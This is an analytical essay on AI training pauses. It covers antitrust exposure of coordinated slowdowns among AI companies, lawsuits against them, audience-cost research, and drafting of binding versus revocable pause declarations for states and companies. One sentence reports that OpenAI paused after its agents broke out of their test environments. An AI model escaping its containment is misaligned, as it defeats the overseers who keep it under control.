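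### The nonprofits' suit against five companies

On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, asked the San Francisco Superior Court to immediately ban Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The companies' own pauses were all much less restrictive.

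The nonprofits rely on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair business practices, and do not claim that any company broke a promise. They argue that the companies are violating state policies on developing frontier AI safely, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. Their evidence includes recent hacking by AI agents and the executives' own warnings. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* mentions Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly".

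A private plaintiff under this statute must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy, so the nonprofits may well meet this requirement. The order they want is harder to justify. A judge would have to decide what makes one model "more capable" than another and then enforce that distinction across most of an industry, and California courts sometimes decline claims under this statute that would require them to make complex economic policy.

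The companies had not responded publicly when the nonprofits sued, and no judge appears to have ruled yet. Anthropic can tell the court that it will not start pretraining its next model before January. It disclosed this delay in its prospectus before the suit, so the delay does not look like a litigation tactic. The delay might persuade a judge that the court does not have to act before the new year, but it would not end the case, because Anthropic alone decides whether to start pretraining in January. To end its part of the case as Nike did, Anthropic would have to promise irrevocably never to build a more capable model, which is what the nonprofits are suing for.

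### The September call for a joint slowdown

Two months before that suit, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the companies slow down together, in three steps. Anthropic would take the first alone, by admitting outside evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. He stressed that the slowdown would give companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and would not halt training.

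Amodei acknowledged that some of the second step was "legally challenging". He suggested that the US government mediate between the companies or issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. He also wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a sensible approach, because a careful company that stops alone loses ground. But an antitrust lawyer would describe the purpose of a cartel in similar terms, since each member holds back because the others do.

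Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support the same day. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman also committed OpenAI to admitting independent evaluators. He welcomed a federal framework for safety but did not think the companies needed to wait for an antitrust exemption. Three days later, OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

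Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini then sued the four companies in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They say the essay and the replies formed an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable, because the products will improve more slowly. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They do not object to each company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

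### Agreement, imitation and public signals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute of 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it does not prohibit companies from doing the same thing independently. If Google reads about Anthropic's delay and postpones a model because it feels less pressure to hurry, it has not made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed a complaint that telephone companies had conspired to stay out of one another's territories, because each company could have decided to stay out for its own reasons.

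An agreement does not have to be written or secret. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose restrictions on rival cinemas. The distributors did so. The Court held that knowing the letter invited joint action and taking part in the plan were enough to establish an agreement.

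The subscribers can argue that Amodei's essay was such an invitation, and that his rivals accepted it in public within hours. But the letter in the cinema case specified a minimum ticket price, while nobody in September named a limit on computing power, a date or a rate of progress. Supporting a slower pace in general falls short of agreeing to keep to one. Much of what the executives said was also a request for regulation, and the Constitution protects lobbying of the government, even by rivals acting together. Lehane's remark about weeks of talks may be more useful to the subscribers than the essay, because a court could let them find out what the companies discussed. They would still need to show that something slowed down as a result and that they lost money because of it.

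They would probably cite the pauses that followed. OpenAI can answer that it stopped in September because a model had reached the internet, and Anthropic can answer that it delayed pretraining to protect its weights from theft. These explanations matter more here than they did under securities law, because a company's best evidence that it decided independently is a reason that would have led it to pause whatever its rivals did. In his November essay, Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as "voluntary and unilateral", which would help the company argue that it acted independently.

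If a court did find an agreement, it would treat it according to its type. Courts condemn "naked" agreements among competitors to restrict output, and they do so without examining the effects. They judge most other cooperation under the *rule of reason*, which weighs benefits to competition against harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could classify a pacing agreement as a restriction of output. It contrasts an agreement to slow down with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

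Good intentions are unlikely to protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts, thinks this decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition. The companies' best reply would be that safety is part of a model's quality, so a common safety standard improves what customers buy, though this argument is stronger for a shared safety test than for a shared limit on the speed of development.

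A company's public statement can create antitrust risk even if no rival accepts it. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, told investment analysts that his company would stop undercutting its only rival, but would go back to fighting for business if the rival did not reciprocate. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, which it can pursue under its own statute without proving an agreement, and Valassis settled in 2006. A company that announces "we will pause training for as long as OpenAI does" is making a rather similar offer. Such a condition gives a state an easy way out of its promise, but in a company's announcement it is the wording most likely to bring in the antitrust authorities.

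Anthropic's current safety policy also makes its promises to delay depend on its competitors, but this is less dangerous because Anthropic doesn't ask a rival to slow down in either promise and has its own reason for the conditions. It thinks stopping achieves little if careless developers carry on.

### What the safe harbours cover

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the government of their venture, they can be made to pay only a plaintiff's actual losses, not the usual triple damages. Four companies could use the Act to set up a joint alignment laboratory. But the Act mostly excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, as a pacing agreement would.

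Companies have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026, but had not replaced them by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. A 2014 policy statement reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers it a useful model for sharing information about vulnerabilities in AI models, but not for coordinating release dates or the pace of development.

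| Conduct | Likely treatment under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| A company delays its own model for its own reasons | Lawful |
| A company slows down after seeing a rival do so | Lawful without other evidence of an agreement |
| A company publicly offers to pause if a named rival does | Possible FTC case, even if the rival ignores it |
| Rivals share attack methods and model vulnerabilities | Usually lawful |
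| Rivals design a common safety test, and each sets its own release dates | Rule of reason; probably lawful if open and narrow |
| Rivals agree on a maximum size for training runs | High risk |
| Rivals jointly ask Congress to impose that maximum | Protected |

### Why the safest pause is the hardest to enforce

Antitrust law therefore favours a pause that a company decides on alone, but such a pause gives its rivals almost nothing to enforce. If the companies signed a contract to make the pause enforceable, that contract would be the agreement needed for a Section 1 violation. A court that found the contract illegal would refuse to enforce it, so the companies could be liable without being bound to pause.

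The law stops a company from exchanging promises with rivals about its pace, but not from accepting obligations to anyone else. Anthropic could let METR, the nonprofit whose evaluators already work inside the company, decide when training may resume, without involving a competitor. Rivals may also make some contracts with one another, for instance to pay for joint testing.

Antitrust law does rule out the assurance that a company in a race would most like to have, a promise made directly to it by its rival. If OpenAI wants to know that Google will stay paused, a promise from Google to METR is a poor substitute, because METR might release Google from it without OpenAI's consent. Governments do not face this restriction, so the United States and China could sign a treaty limiting training runs without any risk under the Sherman Act.

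### Whether the government could remove the difficulty

Amodei's suggestion of government mediation would help less than it seems to. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court said that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity from antitrust law. An agreement reached at a White House meeting would therefore be immune only if a statute made it so.

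On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies committed to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards, and agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Basu (2026) summarised the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements, and the government was not trying to slow anyone down.

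A Justice Department letter saying it does not intend to challenge a particular plan would be more useful. Stanley Woodward, who runs the department's antitrust division, said on 17 September that any frontier laboratory with a concern could have a meeting but none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A letter would not stop private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers from suing, though a court might find it persuasive.

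One existing statute, the Defense Production Act, goes further by giving companies a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones, for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. Medical suppliers made such an agreement during the Covid-19 pandemic. However, the president must first find a threat to national defence, and the act is mainly meant to get things produced. Using it to slow an industry down would stretch that purpose, and Trump has shown no wish to do so.

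Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, which would make a pacing agreement lawful and allow the companies to sue one another for breaking it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has said "there is no world" in which he would agree to that, and most of the Chamber's experts also opposed it. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, because the combination would shield them from new competitors. His worry is reasonable, since the four leading companies could agree on a pace that suited them and safety rules that smaller developers could not afford. Even with an exemption, the agreement would not bind any company that refused to join.

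A law that limited every frontier developer directly would avoid most of these difficulties. Companies would not be conspiring by obeying a statute, and a regulator could enforce the limit whether or not their rivals agreed. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei calling regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to set the pace, because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate. The article objects that such rules would burden newcomers most. That is a good reason to apply them only to the largest training runs, but it is not an antitrust objection, since legislators may restrict competition in ways that companies may not. Until Congress passes such a law, a company that wants to slow down must be willing to do so without knowing whether its rivals will follow.

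## Writing a declaration to bind, or to stay revocable

A government or company that decides to pause must also choose how firmly to commit itself. Rivals will find a binding pause easier to believe, but the party that declared it must keep to it even if those rivals race ahead. Rivals will discount a revocable pause because it is easier to abandon.

### What a declarant gains by giving up options

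The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can improve its position by removing some of its own choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy that sees the fire knows the army will have to fight. Promises work similarly. Schelling noted that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. No firm wants to be sued, but one that couldn't be would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts. A state that no court can judge has the same difficulty making a credible promise to stop training AI models.

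A commitment of this kind works only if the other side can see it and believes that the party making it cannot easily undo it. Training pauses meet neither condition well.

In a 1997 article, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a leader can make an announcement believable. She can *tie her hands* by arranging to suffer a penalty later if she goes back on her word, or *sink costs* by taking a loss now that she can't recover whatever she does later. Staking her reputation on a public statement ties her hands, while an expensive military build-up is mostly a sunk cost. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, because a leader who keeps her word avoids the penalty. They also run a greater risk of war, because they can no longer back down without suffering it.

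Anthropic cannot recover most of what it loses by delaying. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of Amodei's essay that calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote in October that an earlier delay, holding back the Mythos model from February to June, had probably used up much of a lead of several months. Accepting these permanent losses is fair evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but it does not restrain the company in January, because by then the time will be gone whether or not Anthropic keeps waiting.

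Anthropic's 2023 policy was closer to an attempt to bind itself. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, described its general nature as "unilateral commitments" in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. But Anthropic kept the power to amend the policy, so it risked only criticism if it abandoned those commitments.

### Whether voters punish a broken promise

Voters may constrain democratic leaders. Political scientists call the domestic penalty for making a public threat and then backing down an *audience cost*. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence that such costs exist.

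He gave more than 1,000 American adults a short story in which one country invades another. In one version, the US president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In the other, the president threatens to push the invaders out by force but then does nothing. The invasion succeeds in both, so any difference in opinion comes from the empty threat. Of those who read about the threat, 49 per cent disapproved of the president's handling of the crisis, compared with 33 per cent of those who read that he stayed out. The audience cost was therefore 16 percentage points. It was larger when the president had gone further before backing down, for instance by deploying troops.

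A pause is a promise not to act, so a closer test is how people respond when a leader breaks such a promise. Levy and colleagues (2015) ran that experiment in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*. Some respondents read about a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then sent troops. He lost support, but less than a president who threatened to intervene and then stayed out, partly because respondents treated new information differently in the two cases.

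That result gives a declared pause some support, but probably not much. A president who resumed training would nearly always claim to have new information, such as a rival's progress. Voters also have to learn that she has resumed. *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev, 2006) models voters who learn about a policy's quality from the opposition and the media, both of which may mislead them. A training run is also easier to hide than an invasion, and journalists may not find out about one for months.

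The experiments also leave out what a leader loses by keeping the promise. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck objected that Tomz did not compare what a leader loses by backing down with what she loses by going to war. A president might accept a 16-point loss if she thought the pause would soon give a rival a military advantage. Bearce and Cook (2015) described the results of such research up to then as somewhat mixed.

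None of these studies was about companies. A company's audience is its staff, customers and investors, whose interests differ from those of voters. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that about two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but also notes that a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. A company's audience may therefore punish it more for pausing than for abandoning the pause.

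### When binding is worth the extra risk

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a pause is worth 4 to the declarant if its rival reciprocates and costs it 1 if the rival does not, while carrying on as before is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival reciprocates, the average value of the pause is

4*p* − 1(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1,

which is positive when *p* is above 1 in 5.

Now suppose the pause is binding, so the declarant has to stay out of the race for longer after the rival has ignored it. If that raises the cost of failure from 1 to 4, the average value becomes

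4*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 4,

which is positive only when *p* is above 1 in 2.

A binding pause is therefore better only if it makes the rival much more likely to reciprocate. If a revocable pause has a 40 per cent chance of reciprocity, its average value is 1, and a binding pause is worth more only if it raises that chance above 62.5 per cent. If the revocable pause has a 60 per cent chance, the binding one needs more than 75 per cent.

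An exit clause can limit the loss if a binding pause fails. If the pause ends automatically when the rival has not responded after a few months, that loss might fall from 4 to 2. The binding pause is then worthwhile when *p*, the chance that the rival reciprocates, is above 1 in 3. It is better than the revocable pause, which has a 40 per cent chance of reciprocity, when *p* is above 50 per cent. The declarant is still bound if the rival does respond, which is when the rival most needs the assurance.

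The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the rival's response as random, but a rival that knows the pause will end in June can wait. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from a pause that nobody copies. If the extra time for safety work were worth 1, a revocable pause that the rival didn't match would leave the pausing party no worse off.

The result depends most on how bad failure could be. If stopping alone let a careless company take a permanent lead, and that counted as a loss of 20, the pause would be worthwhile only when *p* was above 5 in 6. Much of the recent argument about unilateral pauses is about whether that number is realistic.

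### The dispute between Alexander and Irving

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks an AI company that stops alone could do great harm. In *Against SURA* (2026), he criticised "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", his name for the position that safety-minded companies should stop, their employees should quit and safety-minded countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if others carry on. The blogger thezvi quotes this definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander objects that the position's supporters have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

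Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause but doubts it will happen. Without one, he thinks the best hope is that the most careful companies are ahead when AI becomes really dangerous. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises this fallback plan in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the careful companies would build a lead, pause together at the critical point, work on making one system safe, and release it just before their rivals caught up. A company that stopped today would have no lead to use up during that pause.

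Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies that every side can think of itself as the careful one, and that developers will all race if each trusts itself more than the others and sees that as a reason to race.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, made an objection that matters more for drafting. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (3 November 2026), he argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capability research too. It defines the pause for its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. It moves staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if the others do not follow.

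This answers much of Alexander's objection, because the company risks a few months rather than its whole position. In a later reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander said his first choice would be a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second would be a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He rejects pressing one side to "unilaterally surrender", but a pause that lapses is hardly a surrender. He could still reply that when companies are only a few months apart, a pause of that length may erase the leader's whole lead.

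Campaigners who protested outside AI companies in March 2026 wanted each company to promise to stop if all the others agreed to. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally accepted something like this in principle, while Anthropic had expressed interest without committing. Such a promise looks easier to obtain than an immediate halt, because a company doesn't have to stop until all the others agree to.

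Irving denies that a conditional promise is always easier. A company that makes one must later act on "ambiguous, game-theoretically-informed evidence" about its rivals, which companies seldom do. The pauses of 2026 support him. OpenAI paused after its agents broke out of their test environments, and Anthropic attributed its November delay to its own security and alignment standards. Neither said it had paused because it expected a rival to follow.

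Irving's own proposal has the same difficulty, because his company has to decide whether its pause caused others to pause. A rival might slow down for unrelated reasons, or announce a halt that nobody can confirm. Managers who are losing customers would probably treat unclear evidence as permission to restart. The best solution is to replace that judgement with a date and a document. For example, the pause could end on 1 July unless the rival has published a matching commitment by then.

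### Clauses for a state

The two sample declarations below apply that solution to a hypothetical country, X, whose foreign minister signs the text. X wants two leading AI powers, A and B, to adopt the same limit. Both samples use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from the earlier example.

| Element | Binding version | Revocable version |
|---|---|---|
| Status and addressee | "X makes this declaration to all states, which may rely on it. X intends it to create a legal obligation." | "This statement informs the public of current policy. It creates no obligation under international law." |
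| Activity | "X will not carry out or permit a training run above the limit, in its territory or by its companies abroad. It will not permit anyone to use a model trained in breach." | "The government does not plan to license training runs above the limit." |
| Threshold | "The limit is 10²⁶ operations, counting pretraining, later training and all earlier training of the same weights." | The same |
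| Duration | "From 1 January to 31 December 2027." | "The government will review this policy by 31 December 2027." |
| Exit | "This declaration ends on 1 July 2027 unless A and B have each enacted the same limit by then. After that, X may withdraw only if the inspectors report that A or B has permitted a run above the limit." | "The government may change this policy at any time and for any reason." |
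| Notice | "X will give all states 14 days' written notice before it withdraws." | "The government will try to announce any change 30 days in advance." |
| Outside checking | "The inspectors named in the annex may examine the power and computing records of any data centre above 5 megawatts within seven days of asking." | "The government will publish the number and size of licensed runs every three months." |

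The binding text removes most of the doubt about whether X intends to be bound, because X expressly accepts a legal obligation. X cannot leave merely because it regrets the declaration. It could still argue under the International Law Commission's tenth principle that circumstances had changed fundamentally, but it would find it hard to base that argument on a rival's progress, because its own exit clause already addresses that.

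A revocable declaration can use the same number and counting rule as a binding one. To keep its freedom, a government need only say that it may change the commitment, though governments often make political commitments vague for this purpose. Rivals can check compliance with a precise policy, and its precision does not make it more binding if the government has plainly denied any intent to be legally bound.

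Fourteen days is short notice by the standards of treaty law. A longer period would protect countries that had relied on the declaration, but X withdraws only because A or B has already broken the limit. With newer chips, a large cluster can complete a run of this size in less than 12 days. If X had to wait 90 days, the violator could train several more models in that time.

The inspection threshold is based on how much power a hidden training run would need. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips took about 290 days to reach the limit and drew 14 megawatts. A cheat would have to spread the chips over at least three sites to keep each site below 5 megawatts. That is possible, but it would make training slower and harder to organise.

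X's declaration cannot give inspectors access to A or B. Unless those countries accept inspections in their own declarations, the inspectors would have to rely on satellite images, chip sales and informers. X might then be unable to use its second exit, even if it correctly suspected a breach.

### Clauses for a company

A company that wants to bind itself needs someone who can hold it to its promise. In the binding version below, this is an outside evaluator that agrees to inspect the company in exchange for the promise. The revocable version is a notice on the company's website.

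| Element | Binding version | Revocable version |
|---|---|---|
| Status and addressee | "The Company makes this promise to the Evaluator, which may ask a court to enforce it." | "This page describes our current plans. It is not a promise." |
| Activity | "The Company and its affiliates will not begin pretraining a new model above the limit, on their own chips or rented ones." | "We do not currently plan to begin pretraining our next model above the limit." |
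| Threshold | "The limit is 10²⁶ operations, including any training of earlier weights that the model reuses." | The same |
| Duration | "From 1 January to 30 June 2027." | "We expect this to last until 30 June 2027." |
| Exit | "The pause ends early only if the Evaluator certifies that the Company has passed the tests in the annex." | "We may start earlier if our plans change." |
| Notice | "The Company will publish the certificate 14 days before it begins. The parties will publish any amendment 30 days before it takes effect." | "We will update this page before we begin." |
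| Outside checking | "The Evaluator may read the job records of every large cluster and publish its findings without the Company's approval." | "We will ask an outside evaluator to confirm the start date." |

The amendment clause is meant to protect the public from the company and the evaluator. An evaluator that depends on the company for access, or hopes to work with it again, might release it from the promise too readily. Thirty days would give employees, journalists and regulators time to object.

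The revocable notice is less likely to lead to a claim for a broken promise, but the company has to keep it accurate. If the company begins training while the page still describes a pause, the statement becomes false, with the consequences under consumer and securities law described earlier.

Neither company version has a condition about rivals, because a public offer to pause if a named competitor does could bring an antitrust case. Irving's lapsing pause is therefore easier for a state to write than for a company. A company can get much of the same effect with a short fixed term, such as pausing for three months, watching what others do and deciding independently whether to announce another three. The pause would end by default, so nobody would have to prove that rivals had failed to respond. But a rival considering a pause could not tell what response would persuade the company to renew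 its own.

### Devices that supply enforcement

The evaluator in the specimen can sue, but a lawsuit may take longer than a training run. Several devices can make a breach more expensive or easier to stop, and some work without a trial.

A state can accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice over disputes about a single declaration, as Egypt did for part of its promise on the Suez Canal. X could add: "X accepts the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about this declaration with any state that accepts the same obligation, and will not withdraw this acceptance before 2030." X should also promise to suspend any disputed training run until the Court decides whether to order interim measures. Otherwise, the company could finish the run before the judges met.

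A company can write a pause into a contract with a regulator. In return, the regulator might offer a benefit, such as a government contract or faster approval for a data centre, and keep the right to withdraw it after a breach. The contract gives the regulator a direct claim that readers of a blog post do not have. But a later administration might waive the clause, especially if it wants AI companies to move faster, so the contract should require public notice of any waiver.

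Nike's irrevocable covenant not to sue worked because the smaller company could use it as a defence as soon as Nike went to court. A covenant not to train has no such automatic effect, since somebody first has to discover the training. A company could usefully covenant never to sue or dismiss an employee who publicly reports a breach of the pause. This would burden a company that kept its word very little, while leaving the thousands of people who might know about a training run that broke the pause free to report it.

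A forfeitable deposit ties hands in Fearon's sense because the company loses the money only if it breaks its promise. The size of the deposit has to relate to what the company would gain from a breach. Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If starting a model six weeks early raised revenue by 5 per cent for six weeks, the company would gain roughly $380 million. A deposit of $1 million would not affect that decision, but one of $500 million might.

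American courts often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of proportion to the other side's loss. A standby letter of credit might reduce that difficulty. Under such a letter, a bank promises to pay when it receives a specified document, such as the evaluator's certificate that the company has begun training. The bank normally has to pay even if the company disputes the certificate, and any court case comes afterwards. The money should not go to the evaluator, because it would then profit from finding a breach.

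A consent order is probably the strongest way for an American company to bind itself, but it requires an existing legal dispute. The company and a public authority agree on terms, and a judge issues them as an order. Breaking the order can be contempt of court, and the company cannot change it by publishing a new policy. In a 1992 case about a jail in Boston, the Supreme Court held that a party seeking to modify such an order must show a significant change in facts or law. That standard is an obstacle, though a lower one than the treaty rule on changed circumstances. Florida and OpenAI could settle their lawsuit this way, with an order that requires an outside evaluator's approval before certain training runs.

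The closest equivalent to Schelling's burned bridge is the hardwired pause, a proposal to make only chips that cannot train frontier models. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers behind the proposal, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the pause might last ten years and that the new chips would restrict operations that training requires. He and his colleagues explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that older chips would gradually go out of use. A country that did this alone would take an enormous risk, because it could not quickly rebuild its training capacity if others raced ahead.

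A company could make a milder physical commitment by leasing its training cluster to a customer for the length of the pause. It would earn rent, and restarting early would mean breaking the lease or finding other chips.

### Drafting failures and how to recognise them

Many declared pauses fail before anyone reaches the question of enforcement, and a careful reader can usually see why from the text.

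| Failure | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The text reports a decision but promises nothing | Past tense: "we have delayed" | State what the declarant will not do, and until when |
| The activity has no boundary | "Training" or "our next model", without a definition | Name the stages, the affiliates and rented chips |
| The threshold has no unit | "More powerful than" an existing model | Use a number and a counting rule |
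| The duration has only a minimum | "At least six weeks" | Add an end date or an event that outsiders can observe |
| The declarant judges its own exit | "Until we are satisfied" or "confident" | Let a named outsider certify published tests |
| The condition will never be met | "If every other developer stops" | Name a few states and a deadline |
| An amendment clause cancels the promise | "We may revise this policy" elsewhere in the document | Require notice, and an outsider's consent |
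| Nobody holds the promise | No addressee or counterparty | Name who may complain, and where |

The open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause training "systems more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months, but it didn't specify how to measure power. A developer could have argued that its new model was better at mathematics but worse at writing, and nobody could have said for certain whether the pause applied.

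Agreeing on a better measure is not easy. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested using the perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Perplexity may track progress more closely than a count of operations, which misses improvements in algorithms. But a developer can measure it only once training is under way, and a pause needs a limit that can be checked before training starts. The number of operations can be calculated in advance, so it is the better choice for the main clause, with perplexity as a reason to revise the number later.

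A condition that every rival must stop is attractive because it sounds cooperative. Tech Trenches called the slowdown Anthropic floated in June "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival would always refuse. This describes the legal effect well but is unfair as an account of motive, because Fudan University reports that Anthropic believed a single laboratory would accomplish much less by pausing alone. A declarant that wants its condition to be met should name only the few rivals whose conduct matters.

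A declaration meant to stay revocable can become more binding than the state intended. The International Law Commission notes that a series of statements with the same general thrust may bind a state even if none of them would have done so alone. A president who publishes a carefully worded policy statement and then tells interviewers for months that her country "will never" exceed the limit may therefore make the policy binding. The original text should say that only a signed notice from the foreign ministry can change its legal status, and officials should repeat that reservation whenever they repeat the policy.
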